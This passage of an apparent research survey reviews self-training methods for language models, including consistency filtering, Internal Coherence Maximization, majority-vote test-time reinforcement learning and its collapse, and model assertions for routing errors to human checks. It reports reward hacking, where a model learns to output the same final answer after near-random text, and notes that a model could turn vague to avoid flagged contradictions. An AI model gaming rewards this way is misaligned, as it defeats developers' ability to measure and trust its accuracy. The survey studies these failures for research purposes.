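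A validator that approved every answer would appear consistent, so the test must not reward indiscriminate approval. In some tasks, Li and colleagues asked for a correct answer and an incorrect one and checked whether the validator could tell which was which. In others, the validator chose between two options in random order. GPT-4 was consistent 75.8% of the time across five tasks, and Alpaca-30B, an open model with 30 billion weights, was consistent 59.9% of the time across six.

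They then kept only the consistent pairs and fine-tuned Alpaca-30B to reproduce both halves of each pair, maximising

log p(generated answer | question) + log p(verdict | validation question)

The updated model produced a new set of pairs, more of which agreed, and the researchers repeated the process from the original weights. The tasks included arithmetic, trivia questions, rewriting text in a given style and replying safely to harmful requests. The last two rows below show the average of the published scores for the six tasks. The starting consistency is higher than 59.9% because the model could reason step by step on two of the tasks.

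| | Before | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer and verdict agree | 65.1% | 85.9% | 93.0% | 94.1% |
| Quality of generated answers | 63.9% | 76.4% | 77.5% | 73.9% |
| Accuracy of verdicts | 79.9% | 87.2% | 88.3% | 88.4% |

Filtering was essential, since agreement stayed at 63.4% when Li and colleagues trained on all the pairs, consistent or not. They suggest that the filter works because a pair is more likely to be right when both halves agree, and on trivia, consistent examples scored 10% higher than inconsistent ones.

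Most of the benefit came in the first round. After that, agreement could rise while quality fell, so a developer who tracked only agreement would not have known to stop. In one task, the model had to change one number in a sum to reach a new total. Between the first and third rounds, agreement on this task rose from 82.4% to 97.0%, while the quality of the generated answers fell from 63.1% to 47.5%, close to the 44.1% before training.

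The trivia result matters most for hallucinations because that task tests stored facts. Agreement rose from 79.9% to 96.4%, but the share of correct answers rose only from 66.3% to 67.5%. Training without the filter raised it to 68.4%. On trivia, mainly the verdicts improved. Li and colleagues explain that if one half of the model is stronger, the consistent pairs mostly reflect that half, so only the weaker half has anything to learn.

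Alpaca-7B, a smaller model, gained less. Its agreement on style rewriting rose from 60.7% to 82.2%, but the quality of its rewrites fell from 61.2% to 59.8%. Li and colleagues suspect that too many of the weaker model's agreeing pairs were still wrong.

In the bridge example, the filter adds the pair to the training set only if the model writes 1928 and then approves it. If the model rejects 1928, the pair is dropped, so the filter does nothing useful in that case.

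### Labelling a whole dataset at once

Internal Coherence Maximization, which Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) describe in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, looks for the set of labels that fits together best across a whole dataset. Most of the team worked at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Every item in the dataset is a question with a small number of possible labels, such as whether a claim is true. The method scores a labelled dataset D as follows:

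U(D) = α × Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all other labelled examples) − I(D)

The sum measures mutual predictability, which is how well the model predicts each label yᵢ for the item xᵢ from all the other labeled examples. I(D) counts the pairs of labels that contradict each other, and α sets the balance between the two terms.

A small example from the paper shows why both terms matter. One pair of claims says that lying is more harmless than honesty and that honesty is more harmless than lying. Another pair makes the same opposing claims about cheating on software tests and writing correct code. Logic requires one true claim in each pair, which leaves four possible labellings, including one in which lying and cheating are both more harmless. The model's existing idea of harmlessness then favours the labelling in which honesty and correct code are both more harmless, because each of those labels makes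 the other easier to predict.

The method searches for a labelling with a high U(D), because trying every labelling would take far too long. It labels about eight examples at random, then repeatedly picks an example, gives it the label the model finds most probable given the other labelled examples, and repairs any contradiction this creates. It keeps the change if U(D) rises. If U(D) falls, it keeps the change with a probability that shrinks as the search goes on. It can also return to earlier examples, which lets it correct bad starting labels. The developer then fine-tunes the model on the resulting labels.

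Wen and colleagues tested the method on Llama 3.1 models that had only been pre-trained. Each model had to judge whether a solution to a school maths problem was correct, whether an answer to a TruthfulQA question was true, which of two assistant replies was better, or which of two blog posts a man had written. Models are far better than people at the last task. The table gives the models' accuracy after fine-tuning on three kinds of labels.

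| Task | Benchmark or human labels | Labels from GPT-4o | The model's own labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths solutions | 78.1% | 75.1% | 77.0% |
| TruthfulQA | 92.0% | 81.9% | 90.9% |
| Better reply | 65.5% | 65.2% | 68.0% |
| Author's gender | 80.5% | 77.0% | 79.7% |

Without training, the models scored about 48% on maths, 60% on TruthfulQA and 50% on replies. Wen and colleagues found the results suspiciously good, so they repeated the experiment from a file containing no labels and had one co-author reproduce it with separate code. The human labels for replies came from one annotator per item, which makes them easier to beat.

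The TruthfulQA score is the best evidence here that self-made labels can overcome popular mistakes. A 70-billion-weight model could tell true answers from common falsehoods once training made clear which distinction mattered. But the model only judged answers that someone else had written, so the score doesn't show that it would give the true answer when a user asks the question. Wen and colleagues also couldn't check whether the pre-training data included the benchmark, although they consider contamination unlikely to explain their results.

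The contradiction count I(D) was the less important term, and Wen and colleagues credit mutual predictability for most of the method's success. Removing I(D) made little difference on TruthfulQA, but it was crucial for comparing replies. Without it, the method almost always ended up giving every item in that task the same label, which made the labels perfectly predictable but useless. An older method, which searches inside a model for a signal that satisfies simple rules of logic, reached only 63.0% on TruthfulQA. Many features of a text can satisfy such rules and still be unrelated to truth.

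The method also fails if the model has no clear concept to draw on. Wen and colleagues built a task in which the better of two poems was always the one containing the word "sun". The model did no better than guessing, because its idea of a good poem had nothing to do with that word. The date of an obscure bridge may pose a similar problem. If the year appeared only once in the pre-training data, or never, rearranging the model's labels will not recover it.

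At a larger scale, Wen and colleagues used the method to label 5,000 pairs of replies, then trained a reward model on those labels to score replies during reinforcement learning. They used its scores to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. Another Anthropic reward model rated their assistant about equal, on average, to one trained with human labels. Their assistant did better on chat and safety but worse on maths and coding, where outside checks can catch wrong answers most easily.

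### Why coherence might track the truth

Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, offer a theory of why such methods work. They define the coherence of a set of answers as the logarithm of its joint probability under the model:

χ = Σ log₂ P(answer n | answers 1 to n − 1)

The most coherent set of answers needn't contain the most probable individual answers. In one example, a model has to guess which sauces someone uses. Mayonnaise has a probability of 0.3 for burgers and 0.3 for chips, and other sauces are slightly more likely in each case. But people who use mayonnaise on one nearly always use it on the other, so mayonnaise on both has a joint probability of 0.3, compared with only 0.175 for mustard on burgers and ketchup on chips. Internal Coherence Maximization optimises a quantity closely related to χ, in which each answer depends on all the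 others, not only on the earlier ones.

Coherence also measures simplicity. An answer set with probability P takes about −log₂ P bits to write down in a code based on the model, so a coherent set is one with a short description. Statisticians have long penalised complicated explanations to stop a program from memorising its examples, a practice called regularisation. Qiu and colleagues choose the answers that maximise accuracy on N labelled examples minus this penalty:

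penalty = √[(2 × bits + log₂ e + log₂(1/δ)) / 2N]

Here δ is the accepted chance that the resulting guarantee fails. With 1,000 labelled examples and δ = 0.05, the penalty is about 0.11 for a set of answers that takes 10 bits and about 0.23 for one that takes 50 bits. The longer set has to fit the labelled examples about 12 percentage points better to be worth choosing.

According to the central theorem, the best model to supply the probabilities is the one whose probabilities are closest to those of the process that generated the correct answers. Qiu and colleagues argue that a pre-trained language model is the closest anyone can get in practice. "Best" here means that this choice maximises a lower limit on accuracy in the worst cases, and they acknowledge that another method could do better on typical ones. They have not compared coherence with other penalties in an experiment, and it is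 still a conjecture that coherence alone, without labelled examples, can replace the full objective.

In their own small experiments, a model with 1 billion weights repeatedly revised its answers to 100 school maths problems in the light of its other answers. Averaged over 100 runs, accuracy rose from 24.9% to 35.6% over 40 rounds. It peaked at an average of 45.9%, around round 20, but that figure is inflated because it uses each run's best round. Some early trials had collapsed onto coherent but poor answers, so the researchers steadied the process by drawing half of the new answers from the original prompt. They recommend stopping early if accuracy starts to fall, which requires someone to measure it.

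A conspiracy theory can be coherent too. Qiu and colleagues answer this objection by arguing that the pre-trained model brings in outside knowledge, so a story that conflicts with its training data will score poorly. Their argument is convincing when the training data is mostly right about a subject, but it fails in the second version of the bridge example, where the model's other beliefs support the wrong year and coherence therefore favours the error. Qiu and colleagues leave open whether the model's knowledge is enough to single out the right set of answers.

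The type of model used to score coherence may also matter. Qiu and colleagues checked how closely coherence scores matched the public rankings of eight chatbots. As the scoring model grew, the match improved most for models with only pre-training and least for models tuned for chat. This result is preliminary, and user rankings are a rough proxy for truth. But deployed models are usually tuned for chat, so the pre-trained model a deployed model was built from may be better for scoring its contradictory answers.

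### Rewarding consistency and accuracy together

Pres and colleagues treat several of these methods as ways of optimising the consistency function described earlier, which gives 0 for a consistent set of answers and −1 for an inconsistent one. Their joint objective adds it to ordinary training on known answers or rewards:

maximise L(θ) + λ × E[φ]

L(θ) measures how well a model with weights θ does on the known answers, E[φ] is its average consistency score, and λ sets how much consistency counts. The paper also describes a stricter form, which allows only fully consistent models, and a form that pulls the model towards the nearest consistent set of answers. It classes Deductive Closure Training as roughly one round of this last form.

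The ordinary term is meant to prevent trivial solutions. A model can avoid every contradiction by never giving a specific answer. If it always replies that the bridge opened "some time in the last century", no two of its answers will conflict. Pres and colleagues suggest either training for consistency alongside rewards for helpful and specific answers, or adding consistency training afterwards with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model.

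The size of λ can determine whether a model scores higher by answering or by evading the question. Suppose, for simplicity, that L is the share of correct answers, and that a model gives the correct year, 1932, in 70% of conversations and 1928 in the rest. Two of its answers disagree with probability 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42. With λ = 1, the model scores 0.7 − 0.42 = 0.28, while a model that never names a year scores 0. With λ = 2, the first model scores 0.7 − 0.84 = −0.14, which is lower than the evasive model's score.

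A model that always answers 1932 beats both, but only if the known answers include the year for this bridge. In deployment they usually don't, since a developer who had the year could have trained on it. When the year is missing, L contains nothing about this bridge, so the joint objective is no better than consistency alone at telling 1932 from 1928.

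## When does training on a model's own labels reinforce its errors?

A developer who doesn't know when the bridge opened can still train the model towards the answer it gives most often. Test-time reinforcement learning automates this by training the model on unlabelled questions it receives in use, usually with agreement among its own answers as the reward. This method has produced large gains on maths problems, but it has also produced models that give the same final answer to almost every question.

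### Rewarding the majority answer

The method's name comes from *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). For each question, the model writes 64 responses. A program extracts the final answers, takes the most frequent one as the pseudo-label, and keeps 32 of the responses for training. A response earns a reward of 1 if its answer matches the pseudo-label and 0 if it doesn't. The training algorithm then adjusts the weights to make the rewarded responses more probable. The cycle repeats with the updated model, whose most frequent answers become the new pseudo-labels.

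In its simplest form, the algorithm scores each response by its reward minus the average reward for that question. Suppose seven of ten responses give 1928 and three give 1932. The average reward is 0.7, so each 1928 response scores +0.3 and each 1932 response scores −0.7. If all ten give 1928, every score is 0 and the question adds nothing to the update, so an error that appears in every response gets no direct reinforcement. Training does reinforce a wrong answer that wins the vote but doesn't appear in every response. The answer becomes more frequent until every response gives it, and resampling can then no longer detect the error.

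Zuo and colleagues tested the method on three sets of competition maths problems and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The table shows the single-response accuracy of four of their models before and after training.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9% → 40.2% | 35.6% → 68.1% | 46.7% → 83.4% | 29.1% → 27.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9% → 24.0% | 32.6% → 59.3% | 55.8% → 83.2% | 33.2% → 37.7% |
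| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.6% → 10.0% | 23.3% → 32.3% | 48.6% → 63.7% | 30.8% → 34.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.9% → 46.7% | 57.8% → 69.1% | 82.3% → 89.3% | 48.1% → 53.0% |

Each model trained on the test questions themselves, but without their answers. When Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on one set of questions, its accuracy on the others also rose. Scores improved far less in science than in maths. On the science benchmark GPQA, they changed by between −1.4 and +4.9 points across the six models in the main test. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) tried the method on other models and on tasks outside maths, and found large gains only where the model already suited the task.

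### When the majority is wrong

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, separate two causes of a wrong pseudo-label. The first, which they call population-majority bias, occurs when the model's most probable answer is wrong, so that answer would win the vote however many samples the program drew. The second is sampling noise, where the most probable answer is right but loses the vote through an unlucky draw.

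For a question with two possible answers, let B be 1 if the model's preferred answer is wrong and 0 if it is right. Let V be the chance that the vote goes against the preferred answer. The chance of a wrong label is then:

U = B + (1 − 2B) × V

If the model prefers the right answer, U equals V, and drawing more samples drives U towards 0. If the model prefers the wrong answer, U equals 1 − V, and drawing more samples drives U towards 1. In that case, the label is correct only when the draw is unlucky. The table applies the binomial distribution to two models, one right in 60% of its samples and the other in 40%.

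| Samples that are right | Chance of a wrong label, 15 samples | Chance of a wrong label, 63 samples |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 21% | 5% |
| 40% | 79% | 95% |

Quadrupling the number of samples therefore helps the first model but makes the second more likely to settle on its wrong label. When a question has more than two possible answers, the correct one can win with less than half the samples. If 40% of samples give the correct year, 1932, and the rest split evenly between 1928, 1930 and 1935, the correct year wins given enough samples.

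The developer can't tell from the votes which row applies, because a 60–40 split looks the same whether the 60% are right or wrong. Wang and colleagues conclude that nobody can generally identify this bias without outside information.

In one run, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small model, was trained on its own labels for the 30 problems of AIME 2025, a maths competition. Nearly all the labels were wrong from the start. As training went on, the share of samples giving the most frequent answer rose towards one, and accuracy fell to zero. The run is good evidence that agreement among samples can grow even when the answers are wrong. It is weak evidence that training destroys abilities, because accuracy was only 0.8% before training.

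Their results on 1,351 multiple-choice maths questions from MMLU-Pro are more worrying, because the models could already answer many of the questions before training. After test-time reinforcement learning, the same small model's accuracy fell from 39.5% to 10.9%, and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct's fell from 53.6% to 46.0%. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which began at 43.5%, collapsed before the end of the run. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct rose from 55.2% to 65.9%, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct rose from 72.4% to 76.1%. The two models that improved had started highest, as one would expect if the method works when the majority answer is usually right.

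Wang and colleagues scored each model at the end of a fixed training budget rather than at its best point. This makes the method look worse than a peak score would, but it is the fairer test for deployment, where a developer without labels can't tell when performance peaks.

### Gains that turn into collapse

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with much the same reward on three sets of maths problems and tested it on problems outside those sets. When trained on two of the sets, it matched a model trained on the correct answers. On the third, DAPO, which has 17,398 problems, accuracy at first rose as fast as with correct answers. It peaked after about 400 to 600 training steps and then fell, while the model trained on correct answers kept improving.

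As accuracy fell, the agreement reward jumped. The model had learned to write near-random text followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the question. This is reward hacking, in which a model raises its reward without doing the task the reward was meant to measure. A fixed answer earns the maximum reward because the reward depends only on whether the responses agree. Such a model could give 1928 as both the year the bridge opened and its length in metres.

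He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, a team that includes some of the TTRL researchers, argue that collapse is unavoidable for any reward computed from the model's own outputs. They trace it to what they call sharpening. Let p be the probability of the majority answer. If training ran to completion on one round of votes, the new probability would be:

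p′ = p × e^(1/β) / [p × e^(1/β) + (1 − p)]

β controls how strongly training holds the model to its previous version. Suppose the model gives 1928 with probability 60% and 1932 with probability 40%, and β is 1. Three complete rounds take 1928 from 60% to 80%, 92% and 97%, which leaves 3% for the right year. Real training takes only a small step each round, so the change is slower. He and colleagues prove that p approaches 1 whether the majority answer is right or wrong. The proof assumes that the majority answer never changes.

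Their main experiments trained the small model Qwen3-1.7B-Base on the DAPO problems. At first, majority voting matched or beat training on correct answers, but it later failed as it had for Shafayat and colleagues. They also tried four other rewards based on the model's confidence and varied the sampling temperature, the batch size, the number of samples and the penalty for drifting from the original model. Nearly every setting eventually got worse, and the most stable one lasted about 1,000 steps. Rewarding the probability of a whole response led to very short responses, since each extra word lowers that probability, and rewarding low entropy led to repetition.

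To study sharpening on individual questions, He and colleagues trained the model on 25 maths problems, one at a time, with an entropy reward. The model's top answer switched between right and wrong on only three. On the other 22, training made the model more confident in the answer it already preferred.

However, training on a small set of problems can avoid collapse. Over 600 steps, training on 32 or 128 problems didn't cause collapse, while training on 512 or more did. He and colleagues suggest that a model can memorise answers to a few problems without changing much elsewhere. When they trained the model on 32 problems for which its majority answer was wrong, its scores on two other sets of problems still rose.

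That result seems to conflict with the AIME 2025 run, which collapsed on 30 problems, because the two studies scored different kinds of problems. Wang and colleagues scored the problems the model trained on, while He and colleagues scored different ones. On the 32 training problems, the majority answers were all still wrong after 100 steps, much as in the AIME run. The studies also used different models and training algorithms. Even if training on a wrong year for the bridge improved the model's algebra, that wouldn't help someone asking about the bridge.

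He and colleagues measure when a model collapses. Their Model Collapse Step is the training step at which reward accuracy drops below 1%. Reward accuracy is how often the vote-based reward matches the reward that the correct answer would give. Among seven models, those that collapsed later tended to gain more from ordinary reinforcement learning on correct answers. With settings chosen to bring on collapse quickly, the models collapsed after 14 to 195 steps, and the test used 5.6 times fewer tokens than full training. He and colleagues claim that the test needs no correct answers, but reward accuracy, as they define it, can't be computed without them. Seven models are also too few to show that the measure would work for facts.

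### How wrong labels can cancel out

Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) reply in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* that such explanations look at one question at a time, while training updates the model on many questions together. They first note that before test-time training, a majority vote over 64 samples from Qwen2.5-Math-7B got 66.4% of the MATH-500 problems right, and that after training, the model's single responses did better than that. If training only made the initial majority answer to each question more frequent, accuracy could not have passed 66.4%.

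Each update to the weights is the sum of the changes from a whole batch of questions. A change has a direction, which is the pattern of weights it raises and lowers. Changes from correct labels partly agree in direction, so their sum grows roughly in proportion to the number of questions, B. If the errors from wrong labels point in unrelated directions, they mostly cancel, and their sum grows only with √B. Wilson and colleagues write the relative size of the misdirection as R:

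R² = ε × (sₑ²/s_g²) × [1 + (εB − 1)ρₑ] / [1 + (B − 1)ρ_g]

ε is the share of questions with a wrong label. The typical size of one question's error is sₑ, and the typical size of one question's correct change is s_g. The two ρ terms measure how far the errors (ρₑ) and the correct changes (ρ_g) agree in direction across questions. For an illustration, suppose 30% of labels are wrong, errors and correct changes are the same size, and ρ_g is 0.02, close to a value that Wilson and colleagues measured.

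| | R with 256 questions | R with 2,560 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Errors point in unrelated directions (ρₑ = 0) | 0.22 | 0.08 |
| Errors share a direction (ρₑ = 0.02) | 0.35 | 0.31 |

In the first row, larger batches remove the misdirection. In the second, R never falls below 0.3, however large the batch.

The measurements fit the first row. On five Qwen and Llama models, the errors from majority votes were about as unrelated as those from a random reward. After a correction for sampling noise, updates from votes and from correct answers pointed in the same direction, within the margin of error. In batches of 64 to 128 questions, a question's own label caused less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question.

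At the same error rate, systematic label errors can change a training update far more than random ones. Wilson and colleagues tested this by deliberately corrupting correct labels and comparing the resulting update with the uncorrupted one. They measured the cosine between the two, which is 1 when updates point the same way and 0 when they are unrelated. When they flipped 20% of the labels at random, the cosine stayed at about 1. When they flipped the same share by a rule that marked the longest correct responses wrong and the shortest wrong responses correct, it fell to 0.29. At 30%, the rule reduced the cosine to −0.13, so the update pointed slightly away from the uncorrupted one.

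They also trained Qwen3-4B-Base with each kind of label and tested it on the 134 hardest problems in MATH-500. Before training, the majority answer was wrong on 66 of them. After 20 steps of training on votes, it was right on 13 of those 66, about three times as many as resampling alone would produce. It went from right to wrong on only 3 of the other 68. Almost none of these problems appeared in the training set, so the improvement must have come from training on other questions.

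Training on votes raised the accuracy of a 64-sample vote over all of MATH-500 from 74.7% to 77.2%, but training on correct answers still did better, raising it to 84.5%. Wilson and colleagues doubled the batch size to test whether the gap came from errors that had not yet cancelled out, but it remained.

### Do the two accounts conflict?

The studies mostly describe different stages of training. Wilson and colleagues' runs lasted 26 steps and covered less than a quarter of their 29,000 problems. The longer runs by Shafayat's and He's teams also went well at first. A model can therefore learn from votes while the errors in them cancel out, then collapse later in training.

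The accounts disagree about whether a wrong majority is permanent. The theorem on sharpening assumes that it is, but training on other questions changed it for the 13 corrected problems. He et al. found an example themselves when they trained a model on six problems, one at a time, using a reward that mostly favoured wrong answers. The model's answers to two problems outside the six went from wrong to right. Those two were favourable cases, since training on them directly had also corrected them.

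Wilson and colleagues expect votes to fail when errors share a direction, as with widespread misconceptions, or when the same questions recur until their errors add up. Repetition can't fully explain collapse, because Shafayat and colleagues' model, at 16 questions per step, had trained on at most 9,600 of the 17,398 DAPO problems when its accuracy peaked.

Small batches may be part of the cause. Wilson and colleagues estimated that the signal shared across questions outweighs what is specific to each one only in batches of more than about 37 to 66 questions, depending on the model. Shafayat and colleagues used batches of 16. Collapse also came earlier with smaller batches in experiments by He and colleagues. This evidence is suggestive, but the estimates come from different models, and nobody has varied the batch size while measuring the direction of the errors.

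The final stage of collapse looks like an extreme case of errors that share a direction. Once a model tends to give the same answer to every question, its wrong labels all reward that answer, so they won't cancel at any batch size. Wilson and colleagues saw small signs of drift in their own run. Over nine steps, errors built up slightly faster than unrelated errors would, and the gap between the vote reward and real accuracy grew from 0.09 to 0.15. The gap stayed at about 0.10 in the run with correct labels. Measuring error direction throughout a run that collapses would test whether Wilson and colleagues' explanation covers collapse too. It does if errors begin to align before accuracy falls, but if accuracy falls while errors still cancel, the collapse has another cause.

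Another reason for caution is that Qwen models improve even with rewards unrelated to correctness, as Wilson et al. acknowledge. Some of the gains from voting may therefore have little to do with the votes, particularly where training on wrong labels improved a Qwen model. He et al. found that the base Llama-3.1-8B model collapsed by step 40.

### Repairs that need no correct answers

The simplest fix is to stop training early. Shafayat and colleagues recommend choosing the stopping point using a small set of questions with known answers, so this fix needs some outside labels. Several other fixes are designed to work without them.

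Wang and colleagues use what they call robust reweighting to give less influence to doubtful votes. They train the model on pairs of responses, one that matches the pseudo-label and one that doesn't, to make the first more probable relative to the second. When the vote is close, they put more weight on pairs that already fit the model's current preferences, which limits how far the update can move the model. They weight all pairs more evenly when the vote is lopsided.

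The gains were clearest on the MMLU-Pro maths questions, where Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct rose from 39.5% to 45.3% instead of falling to 10.9%, and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct rose from 53.6% to 64.7% instead of falling to 46.0%. Wang and colleagues report that the method matched or beat the best of three alternatives in 24 of 30 combinations of model and test. These include two, both on AIME 2025, in which every method collapsed. The results table has no error ranges, so small differences between methods may be noise.

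Reweighting reduces the effect of sampling noise, as Wang and colleagues intended, but it can't correct a model's preference for a wrong answer. If nine samples in ten give the wrong year, 1928, the method gives that answer more weight than it would give the right year after a 6–4 vote. Reweighting is therefore least effective on errors that the model makes in nearly every sample.

A memory of earlier labels has a similar weakness. Wang and colleagues' system stores a model's sampled responses to a question the first time they all agree on an answer. If a later vote gives a different answer, the system discards the new label and trains on the stored responses. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct scored 58.4% on MATH-500 with this memory and 56.3% without it. The memory helps the model retain right answers, but it can also preserve wrong ones. If the samples once agreed on the wrong year, 1928, a later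 majority for 1932 would trigger more training on 1928.

Old labels can also slow learning. Wilson and colleagues relabelled a partly trained model's responses with votes from the original, untrained model. Those votes were right almost as often as the current ones (33% of questions versus 35%), but they produced only 63% of the useful update, compared with 98% for current votes. That test replaced every label, whereas Wang and colleagues' memory applies only when a new vote contradicts a unanimous old one. A selective memory should therefore slow learning less, although neither team measured this.

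*Co-rewarding* (2025), in the version He and colleagues describe, rewards a response for matching the vote on the original question and again for matching the vote on a reworded one. This should help when an error depends on the wording. Wang and colleagues tested such a method on the MMLU-Pro maths questions, with mixed results. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct reached 71.0%, the best result for that model, but Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct fell to 10.8% and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct collapsed. *Co-rewarding* also proposes taking the reward from something other than the current model, so that the model can't raise its reward simply by changing its own votes.

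*What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) accepts a majority answer as correct only when agreement is strong, and adds negative labels that narrow the range of answers. It also describes RESTRAIN, which gives partial weight to several candidate labels and penalises responses with low confidence. Wilson and colleagues calculate from published scores that RESTRAIN achieved 81% and 97% of the gain from training on correct labels in two settings. Shafayat and colleagues' simpler method achieved between 55% and 100% in four settings. The settings differ too much to rank the two methods. A strict agreement threshold removes close votes but still accepts errors that are nearly unanimous.

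*ConsistRM* (2026) applies consistency-based self-training to a reward model. This carries a different risk because one reward model scores the responses to every question. If it learns to favour a certain kind of answer, its errors will point in the same direction. Wilson and colleagues tested an existing reward model, unrelated to *ConsistRM*, and found that the resulting update deviated slightly but measurably from the correct one, with a cosine of 0.98 between them. Developers would need to run the same check on a self-trained reward model before relying on it.

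### From maths to facts

None of these studies tests whether training on majority votes makes a model's short factual answers more accurate. The closest benchmark is GPQA, but its science questions require reasoning as well as knowledge. In Wang and colleagues' tests, ordinary test-time reinforcement learning changed GPQA scores by −0.8 to +2.6 points across five models, consistent with the small changes Zuo and colleagues found. MMLU-Pro covers many subjects, but to save computation, Wang and colleagues used only its maths questions.

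Counting votes is harder for factual answers than for maths problems, which usually end in a number that a program can extract. The same factual answer may be worded in many ways. He et al. note that many general tasks lack a suitable rule for comparing answers. A developer could group answers by meaning, as semantic entropy does, but mistakes in grouping would cause mistakes in the labels.

Training on other questions is also less likely to correct a mistake about when a bridge opened. A model that learns to check its algebra on one problem can do the same on the next, which may be how training on votes corrected problems that the model never trained on. But a model can infer almost nothing about this bridge's opening date from the dates of other bridges. Training on other questions might still teach it to recall facts more carefully or to answer in the right format, but it can't supply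 a year that the model never learned.

Li and colleagues' trivia results are consistent with this, since self-training raised agreement far more than accuracy. The results are only indirect evidence, because their method filtered answers instead of taking votes.

Training on errors about obscure facts may do little harm to the rest of the model. If the model guesses the wrong year for a bridge and an unrelated wrong name for a minor novelist, there is no obvious reason for the two errors to push the weights in the same direction. The bridge answer may still get worse, especially if users ask about it forty times a day and the system trains on it each time. Wilson and colleagues' cancellation argument relies on fresh, varied questions, but live traffic is often repetitive.

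Popular misconceptions are a more serious risk, because the training data can lead a model to make the same kind of mistake on many questions. Ganesh and colleagues found that such errors were mostly stable, so the majority answer would often be wrong. Wilson and colleagues predicted that voting would fail in these cases but did not test this. A direct test would train one copy of a model on votes about common misconceptions and another on votes about obscure facts, with the same rate of wrong labels in both sets, then compare the two copies' accuracy on new questions of both kinds.

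## Which contradictions should go to a person or another outside check?

An outside label can correct a majority answer that is wrong, but people can check only a small fraction of a heavily used assistant's answers, so a developer needs a rule for choosing which ones to check. Checking only the contradictions finds many errors for little effort, but it misses the errors that the model makes consistently.

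### Fifty labels for a thousand answers

In the earlier example of 1,000 answers, 120 of the 220 flagged answers are wrong, as are 80 of the 780 unflagged ones. Suppose an expert has time to check 50 answers. The table shows how many errors the expert would find on average.

| Where the 50 labels go | Varying errors found | Stable errors found | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged answers only | 27 | 0 | 27 |
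| A random sample of all answers | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| 40 flagged, 10 unflagged | 22 | 1 | 23 |

Checking only flagged answers finds nearly three times as many errors as checking at random, but it does not reveal that the 80 stable errors exist. Moving ten labels to unflagged answers finds about four fewer errors in total, but gives the expert about a two-in-three chance of catching at least one stable error. With 30 labels on unflagged answers, the chance rises to about 96%, and the developer also gets a rough estimate of how common stable errors are.

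The number of people an error reaches matters too. Suppose users ask a flagged question once a day and an unflagged question about the bridge's toll forty times a day. If the flagged answer has a 55% chance of being wrong and the toll answer has a 10% chance, the developer should expect about one wrong reply every two days to the flagged question and about four a day to the toll question. The toll answer is worth checking first, even though the model never contradicts itself about it.

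### Rules that flag impossible outputs

Some errors break a rule that a developer can write down in advance. A car can't vanish for one frame of a video and then reappear, so a detector that reports this has made a mistake. In *Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models*, Kang, Raghavan and colleagues (2020) turned such rules into short programs called model assertions. They worked with video, heart recordings and LIDAR (scans made with laser light), not language.

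A model assertion is a rule that takes a model's inputs and outputs and returns a severity score, which is 0 if it finds nothing wrong. For street video, the rules flagged cars that flickered in and out of view and groups of three cars that overlapped too much. For self-driving cars, a rule compared the vehicles found by the LIDAR and camera models. For heart recordings, a rule flagged any diagnosis that changed and then changed back within 30 seconds. Each rule took at most 60 lines of code. Kang and colleagues checked 50 flagged outputs per rule and found a real model error in 88% to 100% of them.

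Unlike uncertainty sampling, assertions don't depend on the model's confidence, so they can catch errors the model makes with high confidence. In the video test, they caught some errors at the 94th percentile of confidence among all the model's detections.

A similar rule for language could flag any answer that says a bridge opened before its construction began, even if the model gives both dates confidently every time. It would miss a wrong opening year that falls after construction began. The video rules can also miss errors, because if the detector misses a car in every frame, there is no flicker to flag. Comparing the camera detections with LIDAR can expose that error if the LIDAR model finds the car.

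Several rules together can flag far more cases than people can label. Kang and colleagues treat the choice among them as a bandit problem, named after the gambler who must find out which slot machine pays best while playing them. Their algorithm, BAL, works in rounds:

1. In the first round, it picks cases at random from those that the rules flagged. People label them, and the developer retrains the model.
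2. It counts how often each rule flags the new model's outputs and works out how far each count has fallen.
3. It spends a quarter of the next round's labels evenly across the rules and divides the rest in proportion to the falls. Within each rule, it favours cases with high severity scores.
4. If no count has fallen by at least 1%, it goes back to random or uncertainty sampling.

For example, suppose a developer can label 100 examples and has three rules, for conflicting dates, names and prices. After the first round, date conflicts have fallen by 20%, name conflicts by 5% and price conflicts not at all. BAL splits 25 labels evenly, about eight per rule, then gives 60 more to dates and 15 more to names. Price conflicts get only about eight labels, even if they harm users most, because BAL favors the rules whose alarms are easiest to reduce.

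BAL also assumes that fewer alarms mean higher accuracy. That assumption is safer when people supply the labels than when training rewards agreement directly. But a language model could trigger fewer alarms by becoming vague, so the developer still has to measure accuracy.

BAL's best result of the three was on the street video, where it reached 62% mean average precision, a standard measure for object detection, with 40% fewer labels than random or uncertainty sampling. After five rounds, it led both methods by 1.5 points. It also beat them on the self-driving data. The heart recordings had only one rule, so BAL had nothing to allocate and roughly matched uncertainty sampling.

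The rules can also produce labels without a person. If a car appears just before and just after a gap, a program can add it to the missing frame at its average position. If the detector calls the same vehicle a car in most frames and a truck in one, the program by default relabels the odd frame with the most common answer. These guesses are called weak labels because they may be wrong. Training on them raised the video score from 34.4 to 49.9, a relative gain of about 45% (the paper gives 46%). The self-driving score rose from 10.6 to 14.1, and accuracy on heart recordings rose from 70.7% to 72.1%.

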